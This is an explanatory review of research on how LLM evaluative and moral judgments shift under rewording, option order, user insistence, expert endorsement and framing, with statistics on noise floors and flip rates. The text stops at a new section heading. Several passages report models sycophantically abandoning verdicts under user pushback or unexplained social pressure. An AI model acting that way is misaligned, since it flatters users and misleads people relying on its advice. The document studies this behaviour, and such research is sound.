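# How stable a language model's evaluative judgments are under persuasion

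## Evaluative judgments and the inputs that can move them

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text and writes replies to what people type. Many of the questions people ask it are factual, but they also ask which of two job offers is better, who was in the wrong in a family quarrel, or whether a punishment is fair. An answer to one of these evaluative questions is an evaluative judgment, which concerns what is better, worse, right, fair or deserved rather than what the facts are. A comparative judgment is an evaluative judgment that ranks one option against another. Researchers study the stability of these judgments by examining how much they change when someone rewords the question, objects to the answer or argues for the other side, and whether the change was a mistake.

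People already rely on such answers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives in roughly 6% of a random sample of a million conversations with the company's Claude models from March and April 2026. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the US federal judges who responded to a survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though not necessarily to help reach a verdict. AAA-ICDR (2025), a large arbitration body, offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that two parties argue on documents alone, though human arbitrators revise and authorize each outcome. Developers also use language models, called model judges in this role, to grade text. When Anthropic trained newer models to give better relationship advice,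 Claude wrote two responses to each invented scenario and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles, so an unstable judgment in that role can affect how the next model behaves.

### A choice is a probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers.

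Suppose a city can fund a new bus line or a new library, but not both, and someone asks a model which is better. The model might answer "bus line" in seven conversations out of ten and "library" in the other three. Its judgment is then best described as a 0.7 probability of choosing the bus line, and any single answer is one draw. Two draws on the same question will sometimes disagree, and the rate at which they do is the noise floor. Researchers compare this with the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict differs between two conditions, such as before and after an objection.

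A flip rate can mislead about how strong an input was. A push that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6 is larger than one that lowers it from 0.55 to 0.45, yet only the smaller push changes the majority answer. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, describes the relation with a formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s))

Here p is the probability of choosing an option, and θ is how strongly the model favours it, on a scale from −1 to +1. The effect of the question's form is m, and the opposite form has the effect −m. The term s sets how closely the choice follows the preference. When s is small, the model nearly always picks the option it favours.

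With s = 0.2 and m = 0.1, a model that has no preference between the bus line and the library (θ = 0) answers "bus line" 62% of the time under one form of the question and 38% under the other. A model that clearly favours the bus line (θ = 0.6) gives that answer 97% and 92% of the time. The push is the same size in both cases, but it changes the answers much more when the model is close to undecided. So a model can look stable simply because it was tested on questions where it had a clear preference. Huang found examples of both real and apparent stability on a common set of 18 moral dilemmas. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning switched off, was near a tie on 17 of them and still showed almost no push from the wording. Gemini 3 Flash also showed little overall bias, but it was near a tie on only three, and in the fitted formula its low bias came from two large pushes in opposite directions.

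### Three ways to read a judgment

The most common method is the forced choice, in which the model must pick one of the options listed in the prompt. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) used a typical version, in which the model is given two situations and must indicate which is morally worse by replying with only a number. Such replies are easy to collect and count, so a researcher can ask many times and estimate p directly.

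One drawback of forced choice is that a model with no preference must still name an option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing an option. When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of those two answers in 48.2% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, and a forced choice would have recorded a preference in all of those cases.

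The other problem is that the model may be responding to the answer format. In a yes-or-no question, the verdict is tied to the word "yes" and to where that word appears, and Huang varied the three separately. On a scale where the largest possible pull is 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a pull of 0.70 toward the word "no" and 0.21 toward whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had almost no pull toward either word, but it had a pull of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed, even when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no". Reordering the printed answers would not reveal this tendency. A model that has it might affirm that it approves of funding the bus line and, in a separate conversation, affirm that it opposes it.

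Ratings avoid some of these problems. The model scores each option separately, say 5 out of 10 for the bus line and 7 for the library, and the difference shows which option it prefers and how strongly. Ratings also allow ties. Huang measured θ this way, using 24 versions of the rating question that differed in scale, wording and which end of the scale meant "good". Estimates from equivalent versions typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21, whereas the biases in the yes-or-no answers reached 0.9. Ratings were clearly steadier in that experiment, though a coarse scale can still hide a small preference.

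In a free answer, the model responds in its own words, and a person or a second model then identifies the judgment. How well this works seems to depend on what the prompt asks for. Huang asked models to say in their own words which of two courses of action they would take. Of 23,035 replies, 97.5% contained a clear decision, and judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored. The results also correlated closely with the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87.

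Results were much less clear-cut in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), which gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B people's accounts of everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum. Without instructions, the models blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of replies, compared with 38.2% when the prompt demanded a verdict from a fixed list. On the unaltered accounts, 21% of the replies given without instructions contained no verdict. Part of the gap may come from how the replies were classified, since two people who sorted 100 of them into five verdicts agreed on only 66.1%. Huang's models were also newer and the dilemmas starker, but most of the difference is probably because Huang's prompt asked for a decision and the Reddit prompt did not.

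The earlier studies cited in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, do not settle which answer format to trust. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers become more random once researchers correct for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found that models show stronger cultural tendencies when they answer without fixed options, while Moore and colleagues found multiple-choice and open answers fairly consistent. A verdict that appears in only one format is weak evidence of what a model favours.

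### Six inputs to one comparison

In the city example, suppose the bus line would also reach nine in ten districts, and the model has answered that the bus line is better. The table shows six things that could happen next. Most are persuasive inputs, meaning text in the model's context (everything it reads before answering) that favours one answer, whether or not the text gives a reason.

| Input | In the example | Should the verdict move? |
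|---|---|---|
| Options swapped | The question mentions the library first | No |
| Facts reworded | The bus line "misses one district in ten" | No, if the facts really are the same |
| User insists | The user repeats that the library is better | Hardly ever |
| Unexplained expert endorsement | The user reports that a planning expert prefers the library | Slightly at most |
| Argument | The user reasons that a large benefit to a few people who lack books matters more than a few minutes saved for many | If the reasoning is good |
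| New fact | The bus line duplicates an existing one | Yes, toward the library |

Swapping the order of the options adds no information about buses or libraries. If the model picks whichever option comes first, it chooses each one once across the two orders, so we can't tell from its answers which it favours. For this reason, *Do large language models rank moral values?* presented every pair in both orders. The order of scenarios also affects human moral judgments, and it is unsettled whether the effect is larger in models.

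Rewording is harder to judge. Framing changes how the same facts are described. "Reaches nine in ten" and "misses one in ten" are equivalent by arithmetic, but few real rewordings are so clearly equivalent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold first-person stories in the third person, and two reviewers who checked 100 of the study's altered texts judged that every one preserved the central conflict. The researchers nonetheless concede that changing the narrator can alter who seems to have acted, or with what intent, and that this can matter morally. A researcher therefore has to show that the two texts support the same conclusions before calling a flip a framing error.

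Insistence and unexplained endorsement are both social pressure, meaning cues that support an answer without explaining why it is correct. A user's insistence shows what the user wants, which matters very little to which project is better for the city, though it would matter if the question were which project this user would enjoy more. A model that changes its judgment of which is better for the city because the user holds a different view is showing sycophancy.

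Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations where the user did not push back and in 18% of those where the user did. Pushback may not explain the whole difference. Relationship conversations had both the most pushback and an unusually high rate of sycophancy, so the topic could have contributed to both. A Claude model also scored the conversations, although staff checked a small subset by hand.

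An expert's endorsement is a harder case, since people reasonably rely on experts. A planner may know how many passengers a bus line will attract but has no comparable authority on whether transport matters more than reading, and the model cannot check that the planner exists. A small drop in the probability of "bus line" would be defensible, but a complete reversal would need stronger grounds. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) used expert endorsements and claims about what most people think because neither explains why an answer is correct.

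The same ambiguity affects milder cues. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line saying that other people blamed the narrator, verdicts against the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points. The increase alone doesn't show whether the models treated the line as evidence about what had happened or conformed to other people's opinion.

An argument offers a reason that bears on the question, but it need not contain a new fact. The argument in the table is that known benefits should be weighed differently. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) separated factual arguments from value-based ones by instructing one model to persuade another either with facts and research or by connecting its view to the other model's values. Value-based arguments are harder to assess because people who agree on every fact about the bus line can still disagree about how much weight its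 benefits deserve.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) consider models as legal decision tools. They argue that a fair hearing requires some possibility that either party could persuade the judge, but that the outcome should depend on the merits of the case and not on the skill of the advocates. In the city example, a change of answer is a warranted update if the argument justifies it and a capitulation if the input gave no adequate reason.

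The duplicated route is the clearest reason to change the judgment, because it removes much of the benefit expected from the bus line. A model that ignored it would be unresponsive, even if its answers were consistent. The verdict doesn't have to flip, though, since the existing line might be badly overcrowded. If the model had favoured the library from the start, the new fact would only make it more likely to do so again, and a flip rate would not measure that change.

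People's judgments also shift when details are added, so a shift alone does not show a defect specific to language models. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) surveyed people, who chose the rule-breaking action 56.8% of the time before any context was added. Relational, emotional and consequentialist context each made that choice more common.

### Why tests of refusal leave the question open

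Developers publish extensive tests of how models behave under difficult requests, but most concern refusal. In its report on GPT-5, OpenAI used language models to check whether each reply was "not_unsafe", meaning it contained nothing unsafe under the relevant company policy. OpenAI kept that measure for GPT-5.6. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported safer responses to unsafe requests and fewer unnecessary refusals.

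These tests can catch both wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance because the developer has a rule that sorts the requests into harmless and harmful beforehand, so a model can't pass by refusing everything or nothing. There is no such rule for deciding whether the city should fund the bus line. If a tester only counts how often the model abandons its answer under pressure, a model that ignores every objection gets a perfect score. Counting only how often it accepts good corrections gives a perfect score to a model that accepts every objection.

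Kim and Flanigan tried to measure persuasion in both directions, using the answer key of an existing ethics benchmark as the standard. They pushed each of nine models toward the key's answer when the model had disagreed with it, and away from that answer when the model had agreed. Under strong pressure on moral questions, GPT-4o gave up 13.1% of its "correct" answers and corrected 15.3% of its "wrong" ones. GPT-4o-mini changed far more of its answers, at 68.2% and 62.4%, and was no more selective. Neither model responded much to whether the pressure pointed toward or away from the key's answer, but testing only pressure away from it would have made GPT-4o look sound and GPT-4o-mini look weak.

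However, this standard has a serious problem. Before any pressure, the nine models agreed with the key on an average of 50.3% of the moral questions, about the same as random guessing between two answers. If the key has so little to do with what the models respond to, similar rates in the two directions are unsurprising. The models may be unable to tell good pressure from bad, or the key may be a poor guide to which pressure is good.

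Suttle and Lillis did not use an answer key. They took 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had split, and measured how much a model's decision depended on which of several AI advocates had written each side's argument. They point out that this measure alone can't show why a model seems hard to persuade. The model might have analysed the case and held to its own view, or it might be unable to tell strong arguments from weak ones and pick, for example, whichever party comes first. To separate these explanations, they also varied the order of the parties and ran trials with only one advocate. Some of the models may have seemed firm because they could not tell good arguments from bad.

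## Telling a real change of verdict from random variation

A change of verdict is a capitulation or a warranted update only if the input caused it. Suppose a model choosing between a bus line and a library picks the bus line with probability 0.9. If someone asks it the same question twice, the two answers differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If an objection lowers the probability to 0.8, the answers before and after the objection differ 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of the time. The objection moved the probability by only 0.1, and repeating the question without it would have produced most of those flips, so a 26% flip rate doesn't mean that the objection overturned a quarter of the model's verdicts.

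Subtracting the noise floor helps, but the remaining 8 points are still not a reliable measure of the shift. The table repeats the calculation for two other inputs.

| Probability of "bus line" | Flip rate | Noise floor before the input | Average of the floors before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.9 to 0.8 | 26% | 18% | 25% |
| Falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| Rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | 42% | 48% | 33% |

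A fall in the probability of a verdict from 0.5 to 0.4 is as large as a fall from 0.9 to 0.8, but it does not raise the flip rate, because repeated verdicts already differed half the time. A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 is three times as large, yet it brings the flip rate below the rate at which verdicts differed without persuasion, because the model's verdicts become more consistent.

The average of the two floors is a better thing to subtract. If p is the probability before the input and q the probability after it, then

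p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The excess equals the square of the shift in probability, so it is zero only if the probability did not change. Small shifts are therefore hard to detect, since a shift of 0.1 produces an excess of one percentage point. Measuring the excess requires repeated runs under both conditions.

A more direct method is to estimate both probabilities and subtract one from the other, which also shows the direction of the change. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* did this with 60 answers per scenario, spread over three forms of the question and both orders of the options. It also counted how many scenarios were close to a tie. With 60 answers, the standard error is still about 0.06 for a probability near 0.5, so a shift of 0.1 is hard to establish for one scenario but much easier as an average over hundreds.

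The noise floor also depends on how many times the researcher repeats the question. If a model picks one of two options with probability 0.9, two answers will differ 18% of the time, three answers will include a disagreement 27% of the time, and ten answers will include one 65% of the time. *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used the strict criterion that all ten answers must match. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every item, while Mistral-7B never changed an answer. But GLM4-9B never changed its answer on choices between two actions. So a noise floor measured on one kind of question can't be assumed to hold for another.

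### Repeats at temperature zero

Researchers often try to remove the noise by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random each draw is, and at zero the software should always take the most probable token, so a model that gives the bus line a probability of 0.55 would look as firm as one that gives it 0.95. In practice, answers from models that companies host still vary at this setting.

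In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured how much a model's verdicts vary between identical runs when it acts as a judge. GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, compared two fixed answers to each of 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that ranks models. Rerunning the same setup moved the overall score by about one point out of 100 but changed the verdict (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. Of the 105 verdicts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved toward one model and 49 toward the other, so the changes nearly cancelled in the average. Changes were concentrated among close calls, with a rerun changing 43.4% of exact ties but only around 5% of the verdicts with the widest margins.

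Yorke then changed the judge's instructions and subtracted the two setups' average floor from the share of outcomes that changed. Telling GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, 6.7 points above the floor. Asking for a bare verdict, with no reasoning and fewer instructions, changed 41.6%, 28.2 points above the floor, mostly because GPT-4.1 declared many more ties. Rerunning the bare-verdict setup changed only 5.6% of its outcomes, so the judge was much more consistent under those instructions, but this is not evidence that its verdicts were better.

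### Entropy and kappa

Two other statistics appear often in this literature. Normalized entropy measures how widely a model's repeated answers are spread over the available verdicts:

NE = −(1 / log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here K is the number of possible verdicts and pₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers are spread evenly across all K verdicts. With five possible verdicts and 15 answers, a split of 14 to 1 gives about 0.15. Normalized entropy is useful for finding the questions on which a model wavers, but it does not depend on which verdict the model gives, so a model that moved from always choosing the bus line to always choosing the library would score 0 both times.

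Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of verdicts and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model finds the narrator not at fault in 90% of quarrels. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with that same rate would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0 and 91% gives 0.5. Yorke used a version of kappa that penalizes near misses less and found 0.763 between reruns of GPT-4.1 and 0.435 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reasonable benchmark for agreement between two different models is therefore about 0.76 rather than 1, because even reruns of the same model don't fully agree.

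Kappa is an unreliable measure of agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. Two reviewers checked altered stories for van Nuenen and Sachdeva and agreed in 98 of 100 cases on whether the edit had changed the intended feature. Kappa was still 0 because one reviewer had said yes every time.

### Why the options must appear in both orders

Repeating a question reduces random error but not a constant pull toward one position. Suppose a model picks the bus line with probability 0.9 when the question lists it first and 0.5 when it is listed second. A thousand repeats in the first order would give a very precise estimate of 0.9. Averaging the two orders gives 0.7, a better estimate of the preference, and half the difference between them, 0.2, measures the pull. Wang and colleagues, whose work *GYROval* reviews, compared mixing the orders with plain repeats on a fixed budget. With GPT-4,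 mixing the orders gave slightly higher agreement, 62.5% versus 60.9%.

Order effects can be large. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four model judges compare 1,200 pairs of texts each, in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, they contradicted themselves by choosing the same position both times in 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. Some of these contradictions could come from indecision. A judge that chose at random would pick the same position twice in half of all pairs, so position bias shows up as repeated choices that fall mostly on one position. Du and colleagues found such a bias in Llama-3-8B, which favoured the second option. After they reordered the options, its choice of action matched its usual choice only 44.6% of the time.

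An effect is much more convincing once researchers have accounted for both random variation and the order of the options. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and four other models on three sets of forced choices in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, presenting the options in both orders in the main set. Rerunning the questions without any persuasive input moved the choice rates by an average of 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, while adding a short cue moved them by 12.3 to 17.7 points. Rates over many trials vary far less than single verdicts, but sampling noise can't explain the gap.

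### Everyday quarrels, edited in eleven ways

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva built a noise floor into their study of Reddit quarrels. They collected 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not one of the judges, alter each post in 11 ways:

- Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
- Two viewpoint edits retold the story without Reddit's vocabulary, once in the first person and once in the third.
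- Six persuasion edits added a line meant to bring blame on the narrator or to deflect it.

The four models chose among five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, everyone was, no one was, or the post gave too little information. Each model judged the original post three times and each altered version once. The table shows how often a model's verdict on an altered version differed from its most common verdict on the original.

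| Model | Noise floor | Surface | Viewpoint | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that flip rates for surface edits stayed within the noise floor of 4% to 13%. The rates do fall within that range across models, but GPT-4.1's was nearly twice its own floor. The floor is also too high, because it counts every story on which the three original verdicts were not unanimous, whereas the flip rate compares one new verdict with the majority of those three. If a model gave one of two verdicts with probability 0.9 and the edit had no effect, the floor would be 27% and the flip rate 12%. Surface edits therefore probably did change a small share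 of verdicts. Flip rates for viewpoint edits are far above the floor whichever way it is calculated.

Individual cases can also be very sensitive even when average sensitivity is low. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) varied morally irrelevant features of an insider-trading scenario, and the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B broke the rule ranged from 0% under some company names to 88.7% under other variants. The range was 70.7 points for DeepSeek V3.1 and 48.7 for Qwen3 235B. These gaps compare the most extreme variants of one scenario, so they overstate the effect of a typical edit, but random variation is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

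#### The direction of the persuasion cues

The persuasion edits flipped only slightly more verdicts than random variation did, but random variation would not produce flips that favor one direction. The three cues against the narrator moved 1,931 verdicts from clearing the narrator to blaming them and 601 the other way. The line reporting that other people blamed the narrator had the largest effect, but the narrator's admission that this had happened before and expressions of guilt also moved verdicts toward blame.

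Together, the three cues in the narrator's favour moved more verdicts toward blame (1,404) than away from it (938). A line saying that the other party habitually behaved badly was the most effective at clearing the narrator. Reports that friends supported the narrator flipped 9.1% of verdicts, the fewest of all six cues. Self-justification instead raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one story, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one when he ended by asking whether he was at fault, but three of the four blamed him when he ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here."

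Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as a reason for doubt. If so, sycophancy is unlikely to be the only explanation, because a model that simply sided with the user would have accepted the self-defence.

#### Wavering models flip more

The models flipped most often on stories where their verdicts already varied between runs. For each of 200 stories, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used one run as the reference verdict and calculated normalized entropy from 14 other runs. The correlation between entropy and flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, though the paper's abstract gives higher figures, 0.37 to 0.71. The predicted flip rate was 15% to 25% at an entropy of about 0.05, and 35% to 55% at 0.4.

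Some of the link between a story's ambiguity and its flip rate would appear even if the edits had no effect, because a model near a tie often changes its verdict when the story is unchanged. Using separate runs avoids counting the same random draw twice, but it doesn't remove this problem. Showing that edits have more influence on ambiguous stories would require measuring how often each story's verdict flips without edits and subtracting that from its flip rate with edits.

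#### Changing how the question is asked

In a separate test on 1,200 original and edited texts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only the way they asked for a verdict. One version asked for the verdict before the explanation, another asked for the explanation first, and a third moved the instructions into the system prompt. The paper's main figure for agreement between these structured versions is 67.6%, with a kappa of 0.55, though its breakdown by model gives averages of 71% to 78%. On unedited stories, asking for the explanation first flipped 22.8% of verdicts and moving the instructions flipped 22.5%. The effect of moving the instructions ranged from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39% for GPT-4.1.

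The two tests used different mixes of stories, so the results don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that the way of asking matters more than anything else they varied. The smaller sample contained equal numbers of four verdicts, whereas 55.6% of verdicts in the full set blamed only the other party. Those verdicts were by far the most stable, with a flip rate of 8.9% under the edits, compared with 54.0% for verdicts that blamed no one. A sample with fewer of the stable verdicts will show more flips whatever the researchers change.

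Having the model reason at length first made its verdicts only slightly more consistent. All three structured versions produced the same verdict in 69.2% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 61.3% and 58.6%.

### Did the edits leave the moral content unchanged?

The two reviewers found the central conflict intact in all 100 texts. One found unintended changes in 19 texts and the other in 8, and their agreement on which texts had them was no better than chance. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the problems as minor, such as shifts in tone or awkwardly placed sentences.

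Some of the surface edits are also questionable. One edit to a story about body image removed a supposedly inessential sentence that gave the narrator's age, height and weight. At least three of the four models changed their verdict, and a person might reasonably have done the same.

The viewpoint edits have a more serious problem, because the question and the answer labels changed along with the story. The models had to say whether the narrator of each original post was "the asshole", using Reddit's labels, but for the first-person retellings they had to say who was "at fault" or "in the wrong", using new labels. These are slightly different questions, since someone can be within their rights and still behave unpleasantly.

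The first-person edit flipped 21.3% of verdicts, even though the original posts were already in the first person and the viewpoint hardly changed. In one published example, the only difference is that "AITA" (Reddit's abbreviation for the question) became "Am I at fault". The third-person edit flipped 27.3%. Most of the 24.3% average may therefore come from the new question, the new labels and the missing Reddit vocabulary, and only a few points from the change of narrator. An experiment that changed the narration but kept the question and labels fixed could separate these effects.

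The persuasion edits were not meant to be neutral, and some added real evidence, since a history of similar behaviour is relevant to who is to blame. The self-justification result is also hard to interpret, because Gemini was instructed to delete any line that contradicted the new one. In one case it removed "I felt bad for blowing up". A narrator who no longer regrets an outburst may deserve more blame, so part of the apparent backfire could be a justified change of verdict.

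### Preferences that depend on the survey

A finding can repeat reliably and still result from how the researchers asked the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined this problem in surveys used to determine which culture's values a model shares. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, three times each at temperature zero. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for an answer's number instead of its wording, often moved the average answer by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.114 is the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A change of format could therefore make a model appear to have moved from one culture to another.

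In a second experiment, the models compared or rated 600 pairs of job application letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models to explain themselves before rating had the largest effect, especially on whether they favoured a long-term or a short-term outlook. Assigning the models the role of hiring manager, applicant or career coach also changed the results. Khan and colleagues regard the roles as interchangeable for this purpose, which is debatable, because an employer and a coach may reasonably look for different things in a letter.

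Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued those lives unequally. Khan and colleagues revisited this finding in their last experiment. When they gave GPT-4o a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that answer for every pair of countries. When they used a four-point scale without a midpoint, a ranking of countries reappeared.

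This undermines the claim that GPT-4o has strong preferences among nationalities, but it doesn't prove complete indifference. The countries' averages in the forced answers differed more than they should have if the model had chosen at random, so it may have a weak preference that appears only when it cannot declare a tie. The forced format itself may also have caused the differences.

Comparisons between models seem more stable than any one model's scores. *GYROval* gave 20 models choices between two legitimate courses of action and varied the role, the topic and, for 11 of the models, the language and temperature. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in broadly the same order. A survey like this can support the claim that one model favors a value more than another does, even when neither model's score means much outside the format that produced it.

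## The same facts in different words

A verdict can also depend on how a text frames the facts. Framing has two forms. In equivalence framing, two descriptions are true in exactly the same situations, as with "200 of the 600 patients will live" and "400 of the 600 patients will die."

Emphasis framing means selecting which facts to present or slanting how they are presented. A city could truthfully describe its proposed library as a building with 40,000 books or as the only free, heated room in town that stays open in the evening, but neither description can be inferred from the other. Retelling a quarrel from another narrator's viewpoint is usually emphasis framing too. In both forms of framing, the framing effect is the difference in the probability of choosing an option between the two descriptions.

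### The disease problem

The best-known framing experiment comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read the same outcomes described as deaths.

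| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Losses (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

All four options have an expected 200 survivors, and each option in the top row matches the one below it. The wording still shifted people's choices by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people tending to avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses.

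However, people may not have read the two versions as equivalent. "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200", and "400 people will die" can mean "at least 400", so the certain option sounds better in the first version. David Mandel found in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) that the effect disappeared when the text made clear that the numbers were exact.

### Is a framing effect always a mistake?

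The argument that framing effects are irrational goes like this:

1. The two descriptions report the same facts, and the person choosing can see that they do.
2. Which option is better depends only on the facts and on what the person values.
3. Changing the description changes neither the facts nor what the person values.
4. So the same option is better under both descriptions, and a person whose preference reverses is wrong at least once.

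The argument does not show which of the two answers is wrong. It also allows someone who finds the options equally good to pick either, but that person would have no reason to lean one way whenever the wording changes.

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), dispute the third premise, because a speaker's choice of words can be evidence about facts the words don't state. In an earlier experiment, McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found that people were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had started out full. Someone who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess that the cup used to contain more.

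The same could be true of a bus line that "reaches nine in ten districts" or "misses one in ten". Suppose planners say "reaches" rather than "misses" 80% of the time when a route covers more districts than usual for the city, and 40% when it covers fewer. If the two cases are equally likely, hearing "reaches" raises the probability that coverage is unusually good from 50% to 67% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4)), and hearing "misses" lowers it to 25% (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6)). If unusually good coverage counts in the bus line's favour, a small shift toward the library after "misses" would be sensible.

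This defence has limits. The wording adds nothing about the city's usual coverage if the model already has that information. It may also show only that the speaker dislikes the bus line, which is weak evidence about which project is better. In an experiment, the researcher chose both wordings, so anything the model infers from them is unfounded, though the model usually cannot detect this.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, in *Frame It Again* (2020), challenges the second premise instead. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who in Greek myth must sacrifice his daughter so that the goddess Artemis will let his fleet sail. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his people, and he would rather fail his people than murder his daughter, yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that this can be rational, because each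 description draws attention to a real reason that the other doesn't.

Someone who thinks of the city's bus line as a way to shorten commutes might prefer to fund the library, then switch to the bus line after thinking of it as the way residents who can't drive get to the hospital. Both descriptions are true and both reasons matter, but the city has to fund one project, and a good adviser would weigh both reasons before answering. Bermúdez's argument can therefore justify changing a verdict when a description brings up a reason the model had overlooked. It gives much less support to a model that has read both descriptions and follows whichever it read last.

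### Gain and loss wording in advice

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test of equivalence framing in language models. Its 240 scenarios cover health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one scenario, a user with $20,000 in savings is thinking of investing $8,000 in a friend's startup and asks what to do. The user reports a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome in one version, and a 40% chance that it will not in the other. The probability of a good outcome was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and the models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

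Across seven models, the recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of cases. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often (63.3%), followed by GPT-5 (33.4%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (32.6%), GPT-4.1-mini (29.2%), Gemini 3 Flash (23.4%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (22.8%) and Qwen3-VL-235B (21.6%). Direct changes between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%.

In at least 92% of the 2,153 changed recommendations, the loss wording made the advice less favourable to the action. Of these, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeating a question in the same wording changed the recommendation 7.1% of the time, while switching between gain and loss wordings changed it 34.3% of the time, so random variation cannot explain the pattern.

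Information leakage might justify some of this effect. A user who mentions the chance of failure may be more worried about losing money, and what that user should do depends partly on how well they could cope with the loss. But the wording is weak evidence of worry, and an adviser who thought the worry mattered could ask about it. Most of the effect therefore looks like a fault, though often a mild one, because a small shift is enough to change a model's answer when it is already close to the boundary between "uncertain" and "no".

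### Asking about the opposite action

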